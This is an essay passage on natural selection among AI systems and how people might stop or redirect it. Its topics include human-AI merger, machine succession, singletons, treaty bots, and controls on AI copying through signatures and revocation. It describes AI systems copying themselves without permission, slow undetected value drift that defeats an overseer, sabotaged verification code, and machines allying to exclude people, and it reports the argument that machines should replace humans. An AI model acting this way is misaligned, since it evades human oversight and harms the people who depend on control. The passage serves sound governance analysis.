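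Parts that join such a unit can lose their independence. When the two microbes merged, one gave rise to the cell's nucleus, which holds most of the genes. The other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its own genes. Rainey warns that humans could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate, and that having created AI would not protect them. But in the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), Hochberg says that such a change would not necessarily be threatening, since many earlier transitions also involved a loss of autonomy and produced more complex and stable forms of life. The stability of the whole is little comfort if the parts suffer, though, and people, unlike mitochondria, can mind being subordinate.

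Shi (2026) adds in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* that even if a human and an AI became one individual in the evolutionary sense, they would need further organisation to share one mind. A merger could therefore leave people with their own minds but little control over what the merged individual did.

Estep recommends merger as protection against both extinction and irrelevance. A hybrid could keep up with AI where an unaided human could not, and it need not look human. Estep counts today's language models as an early stage of merger because people's writing shaped them. That definition is too broad, since a model trained on someone's letters does not keep that person alive. A closer union would also face the competitive pressure Bostrom describes, which would favour hybrids with less biology if the biological part was the slowest and most expensive.

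### Whether replacement would be a loss

Moravec, who regarded intelligent machines as our children, expected people to live well on the machines' work for a time and then fade away like elderly parents. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), has argued that more capable machines will eventually take over from us, and that we should prepare for this succession instead of resisting it. He sees the succession as a further stage in the development of the universe and objects to keeping more capable minds subservient.

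Their view is somewhat persuasive. Evolution will keep changing our biological descendants too, as Hanson accepts. If machines had good lives and continued science, art and friendship, it would be odd to call the future a failure only because they were not biological. Someone who cares only about total happiness could prefer a trillion happy machines to eight billion people.

But parents do not lose their right to food and shelter when their children grow up. People alive today have lives and plans that would go badly if machines took the resources they depend on, and another being's happiness would not make up for their loss. A change is not good just because it is inevitable, and greater capability does not give beings a right to displace others. Most people don't think adults have a right to displace children, even though children are less capable.

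How people disappeared would matter a great deal. Billions would die early or lose their homes if machines priced people out of food within a few decades, but nobody would if people lived full lives and chose to have few children. Moravec's picture of ageing parents fits the gentle version, while the argument from selfish competition points towards a violent or impoverished end. Accepting a gentle disappearance gives no reason to accept a violent or impoverished one.

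Some people would regret even the gentle version, because they want their language, religion or country to continue and would not consider a thriving machine civilisation a substitute. The philosopher Bernard Williams defended this kind of loyalty in *The Human Prejudice*. He thought that if wise and well-meaning aliens decided the world would be better without us, it would be reasonable to take humanity's side. Critics answer that racists also appeal to loyalty to their own kind. The comparison is fair against someone who would mistreat machines that can suffer, but people can want their own way of life to survive without wishing to harm anyone.

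Moravec's comparison of machines to children also leaves out upbringing. Parents spend years teaching a child what they care about, whereas competition among machines would preserve whatever helped a lineage spread. Someone happy to leave the world to machines that shared our best values could therefore still refuse to leave it to whichever machines won that competition.

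## What could stop or redirect the selection

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen, whether the result is good or bad. The term excludes compromises that the main powers would have accepted beforehand, and competition that someone set up for a purpose, such as an election.

Assadi's main historical example is the spread of farming. Farmers got more food from each piece of land than hunter-gatherers did, so their communities grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, foragers had to move away, die or take up farming. Early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease, so most people would probably not have chosen the change. The writer Jared Diamond called it "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi replies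 that it wasn't really a mistake because nobody made the decision.

### Three ways to keep a choice

Assadi names three conditions, any one of which might let people choose their future:

- A world government could ban practices that bring a competitive advantage but lead somewhere people don't want to go.
- With strong multilateral coordination, separate powers could agree to avoid such practices and keep to the agreement.
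- With a strong defensive advantage, each group could live as it liked, because more competitive neighbours couldn't conquer it.

No state has ever ruled the whole world, although the largest political units have grown over history. A burst of economic growth could also let one country conquer the rest. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of the world economy from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent, and a similar burst could give a country that starts at 15 per cent a much larger share.

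Coordination sometimes works without a government. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, agreed to limit the number of licences. They drew lots for numbered fishing spots, moved along one spot each day, and enforced the rules themselves. Countries have also cooperated to limit CFCs, which damage the ozone layer. Coordination on AI is harder because a copied program is harder to detect than a boat in the wrong place, and a country could gain far more by cheating than a fisher could.

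Defensive advantages have protected a few groups. Some hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life because farmers could not yet reach them by sea. Distance might also protect colonists in space, particularly once the expansion of the universe has cut groups of galaxies off from each other, tens of billions of years from now. Shulman's plan to race first and build later depends on a defensive advantage of this kind.

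If an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions fail, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither)

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of a world government, a 40 per cent chance of strong coordination if there is no world government, and a 30 per cent chance of strong defence if there is neither. The chance of having none of the three is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 21 per cent.

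The true probability could be much higher, since a world government might exist and still allow competition. If the conditions prevented an evolutionary future only half the time when they held, the probability of such a future would be about 60 per cent. The lower bound would fall below 1 per cent only if someone gave each condition a chance of about 79 per cent or was almost certain of one of them.

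The figure could also be lower, because an evolutionary future may not be certain even if all three conditions fail. Selection would have little effect if machines copied themselves almost perfectly and nobody redesigned them, or if probes reached most galaxies within two or three generations. If the chance of an evolutionary future when all three fail is 70 per cent, the 21 per cent falls to about 15. That still supports Assadi's main conclusion, which is only that ruling out such a future would be a serious mistake.

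### Changing what succeeds

Bostrom considers two ways to protect agents who value things other than reproduction. One is to prevent purely competitive agents from appearing. Error correction would not be enough, because minds also change when they learn, add abilities or combine modules, and some people alive today would copy themselves without limit if they could. Preventing all such agents might require a society that bans experimentation and self-improvement, which Bostrom thinks would be undesirable in itself.

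The other way is to change which types of agent are fit. Governments can do this through laws, which are part of the environment in which agents compete. A government could ban uploads from outsourcing their mental abilities, for example, but that would lose a lot of useful work. Bostrom prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that keep their abilities, so that outsourcing continues where it is most productive. He doesn't want to eliminate all competitive agents, since many would be harmless and some would make everyone richer.

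A small tax can be enough to stop the selection. In the earlier example, competitive agents reinvest their full 5 per cent return on capital, while the others spend one percentage point of it. If the two groups start with equal capital, and a government takes a tenth of the competitive agents' returns and adds it to the others' capital, both groups grow at 4.5 per cent a year and the agents who spend keep their half of the total.

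But a rival country whose agents all reinvest everything still grows at 5 per cent. If the two countries start with equal capital, the one with the tax has 38 per cent of their combined capital after 100 years and 8 per cent after 500. Its policy stops selection among its own agents but not among countries. A government that foresaw this might give up the policy long before the country fell far behind.

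Bostrom argues that only a singleton could control evolution in the long run, because it has no outside rivals. His examples of singletons include a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, and a shared moral code that includes its own enforcement. A singleton could leave most of its inhabitants' lives alone.

A singleton would have to form before competitors leave for the stars, where a government would struggle to enforce property rights. Bostrom suggests that it could postpone large-scale colonisation until it was able to build colonists with a basic desire to obey its laws. One law would require them to pass this desire on to their copies, with stricter checks as technology improved. If colonising the galaxy takes 100 billion copies, the checks would have to keep the failure rate to about one in a trillion for a 90 per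 cent chance that every copy stays loyal.

A probe launched today at 99 per cent of light speed could reach places about 13 billion light years away, and that distance shrinks by roughly one light year for every year of delay. If everybody waited 1,000 years, they would give up about one part in four million of the reachable volume. That seems a small loss in exchange for time to make colonists reliable, but the calculation changes completely if one rival launches during the pause.

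### The dangers of a singleton

Bostrom accepts that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan on why such a regime might last. Its rulers and citizens would have no free country to compare it with, and it could stop all change without falling behind anyone.

Suppose, using the invented probabilities, that a campaign raised the chance of a world government from 50 to 60 per cent. The chance that none of the three conditions holds would fall from 21 to about 17 per cent. If permanent tyranny is as bad as an evolutionary future, the campaign would do more harm than good if a world government it brought about had more than a 42 per cent chance of being a permanent tyranny. If tyranny is twice as bad, the threshold falls to 21 per cent.

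Well-meaning rulers could also make a mistake permanent. If the great powers of 1700 had been able to fix the world's values for good, slavery might still be legal everywhere. A singleton could reduce this danger by allowing experiments and intervening only when one threatened its constitution, but that would not help if the mistake was in the constitution.

A singleton might instead drift away from its purpose. Assadi cites Hanson's concern that a world government would "rot", as firms, legal systems and software seem to, with no competitor to replace it. Selection could also continue inside it, since officials who are good at winning office and larger budgets tend to end up running it, whatever the founders wanted. A world government would also have to last a very long time to determine the long-term future, since even a million years is only about a thousandth of the time Earth should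 remain habitable.

Even a stable singleton might meet another civilisation, which could happen in 200 million to 2 billion years in the model of Hanson and colleagues. The singleton would then be a local power again, with the same disadvantage as the country that taxed its competitive agents. Assadi mentions this problem but sets it aside. The possibility of such a meeting makes defence more important, because no government on Earth can impose rules on a civilisation it has not met.

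### Advanced AI as a means of coordination

Human institutions drift from their founders' aims partly because people die and their successors disagree. An AI need not age, and it could keep copies in many places and use error correction to preserve detailed goals. If people agreed on those goals once, AI systems might enforce them for as long as the hardware could be replaced. But accurate copying would also preserve a badly specified goal.

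AI might also help rivals to keep promises. Suppose two countries both believe that the first would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. They could avoid the war by dividing the disputed territory 60 to 40. But the first country would be stronger with its new land and could soon demand the rest, so the second may prefer to fight now.

One remedy is for each side to deposit money that it loses if it is caught breaking the agreement. This works only if the deposit multiplied by the chance of being caught is greater than the gain from cheating. If cheating brings $10 billion and inspectors catch half of all cheats, the deposit must be more than $20 billion. No deposit would be large enough to deter a country that expected to rule the world by cheating.

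Another idea is for rivals to build "treaty bots" together, machines that enforce an agreement without taking orders from either side. Each side would have to be sure that the other hadn't sabotaged the design. A 2015 programming contest showed how hard that can be. Entrants wrote innocent-looking programs that were supposed to check nuclear warheads but secretly helped one side cheat. The winning program changed how much data it analysed, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. A country could then get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

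Some writers expect AI systems to avoid such problems by showing each other their code. Assadi doubts this, because even another AI may not be able to predict much about what a neural network will do from its code. If the method did work, and machines could verify each other's promises but people could not, the machines might form an alliance that left people out.

If an AI's goals did drift, its owners might be able to restore an earlier version. Bostrom similarly suggests that an upload could appoint a copy of itself as overseer before a change, with the power to reverse the change if the copy thought it was for the worse. This works only if the overseer notices the drift, controls the hardware and doesn't have the same fault.

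Slow drift is especially easy to miss. Suppose each version keeps 99 per cent of its predecessor's values, and the overseer compares it only with that predecessor. After 100 versions only 37 per cent of the original values remain, although the overseer never saw a change of more than 1 per cent. Comparing each version with the original would reveal the drift, but the overseer would still have to decide which changes were improvements.

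### Controlling replication

While companies still do most of the copying, people have simpler options. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who debated Boudry in PNAS, want central human control over the reproduction of AI systems to remain "absolute and complete", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. In their reply, they compare the situation with the period before COVID-19, when scientists already knew how a new animal virus could reach people and stricter rules could have restricted those routes.

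Control over copying can work without being absolute. Absolute control is probably out of reach, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone with suitable computers can copy it. Suppose each unauthorised copy would make three more on average if nobody interfered, and defenders delete 70 per cent of copies before they reproduce. Each copy then leaves 0.9 successors on average, and an outbreak that starts with one copy ends after about ten copies in total. If defenders delete only 60 per cent, each copy leaves 1.2 successors on average and the outbreak can keep growing.

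Defenders would therefore have some room for error, but less if the copies varied, because deletion would leave behind the ones that were better hidden. This makes it important to catch outbreaks early, when few copies have been made and a well-hidden variant has had few chances to appear.

Besides records of ancestry, Rana and Singh want each approved variant of an agent to carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke. Developers would keep independent logs of risky actions, run agents in isolated environments, and test whether an agent still shuts down in unfamiliar conditions. Agents would not be allowed to obtain cloud computers by themselves. If a fault appeared, the developer could use the ancestry records to find every variant descended from the faulty one and revoke all their signatures. But revoking a signature only stops a program on computers that check signatures.

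Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also want to change selection so that it doesn't reward deception, according to their abstract in The Living Library. Harris's objective tests would be one way to do this, although the charge per token in Pilgrim and colleagues' market was also objective and still had bad results.

Harris also identifies a problem that better tests would not solve. If a program's expected usefulness changes smoothly with its test score and cannot fall below some minimum, selection for high scores eventually produces programs with the usefulness expected of a top scorer. This guarantee fails if one bad program can cause unlimited harm. A million programs could have an excellent average score and still include one that caused a catastrophe. Tests of this kind are therefore better suited to raising the general quality of AI systems than to preventing rare disasters, which requires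 limiting what any single system can do.

### Rules in late 2026

A recital of the EU's AI Act lists models "making copies of themselves" among the risks that deserve attention, though recitals explain the law and create no duties themselves. Developers can show that they meet the Act's requirements by following a voluntary code, whose safety chapter is in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General Purpose AI Code* lists the four risks that the code identifies: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of human control. A model that copied itself without permission would be a clear case of loss of control.

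These safety duties cover few companies. People who drafted the chapter had assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would have to meet them, according to their statement on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act. The duties apply to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. But a program can spread without being so capable, as computer viruses do, so a small model that copies itself might escape the duties.

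The United States has no federal law requiring developers to evaluate risks before releasing an AI system, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a draft bill that the campaign group published on 4 December 2026. Several politicians have proposed stricter rules. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar summarise a bill that would ban superintelligent AI, pause advanced development until a new agency had set rules, and punish violations with up to 20 years in prison. Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that the congressman Ro Khanna plans to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that British lawmakers also have a bill against superintelligence.

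The Sanders and Casar bill would also ban any system with one of six "precursor" traits. These include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. The second trait would cover programs that spread by hacking. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the bill would outlaw systems already in use, since its sponsors say current models have both abilities. That is a serious drawback, although the sponsors may see it as the purpose of a pause.

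Rules against self-improvement and self-replication address different parts of natural selection. A ban on self-improvement would remove an important source of variation, but existing programs could still copy themselves. A company could comply with a ban on unauthorised copying, which would limit reproduction, and still have its AI design every new model. The American proposals are mainly about capability and self-improvement, so they would need a separate rule to limit copying as well.

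Companies also set rules for themselves. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI listed autonomous replication as a subject for further research but did not set formal risk thresholds for it, as it did for biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A company can change such a rule whenever following it puts the company at a competitive disadvantage, which is the weakness Bostrom describes in local restraint. A national ban has a similar weakness, which Sanders and Casar try to address by committing the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls.

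### Cost and chance of success

Assadi measures how tractable a problem is by how much the best achievable effort would lower its probability, and suspects that in this case it would not lower it much. People who fear an evolutionary future usually think competition has shaped history more than deliberate choice has. If they are right, they should also doubt their own ability to change the course of history.

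This doubt applies most to plans for a singleton. A singleton might stop the selection completely, but nobody knows how to create one safely, and a bad one could be impossible to undo. A treaty between the leading AI powers would be less dangerous because its members could leave, but for the same reason it might not last. It would also need inspections that can find hidden computers.

The doubt is weaker for control of replication, since people still own the computers and do most of the copying. A rule requiring records and signatures would be cheap, and a government could repeal it if it proved useless. If the rule lowered the chance of a disaster by only one percentage point, it would be worth any cost up to a hundredth of the harm. It would work well against careless companies but poorly against someone who wanted a program to spread.

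Inspecting every large data centre would catch more deliberate offenders, but it would be more expensive, and an agency that could see what every computer was running could spy on everyone who used them. Inspectors could limit this risk by checking only signatures and the number of copies, not the content of people's work. People would have to maintain whichever controls they chose, because in Lo and Zhao's model helpful behaviour fades after control ends if selfish systems still spread faster.
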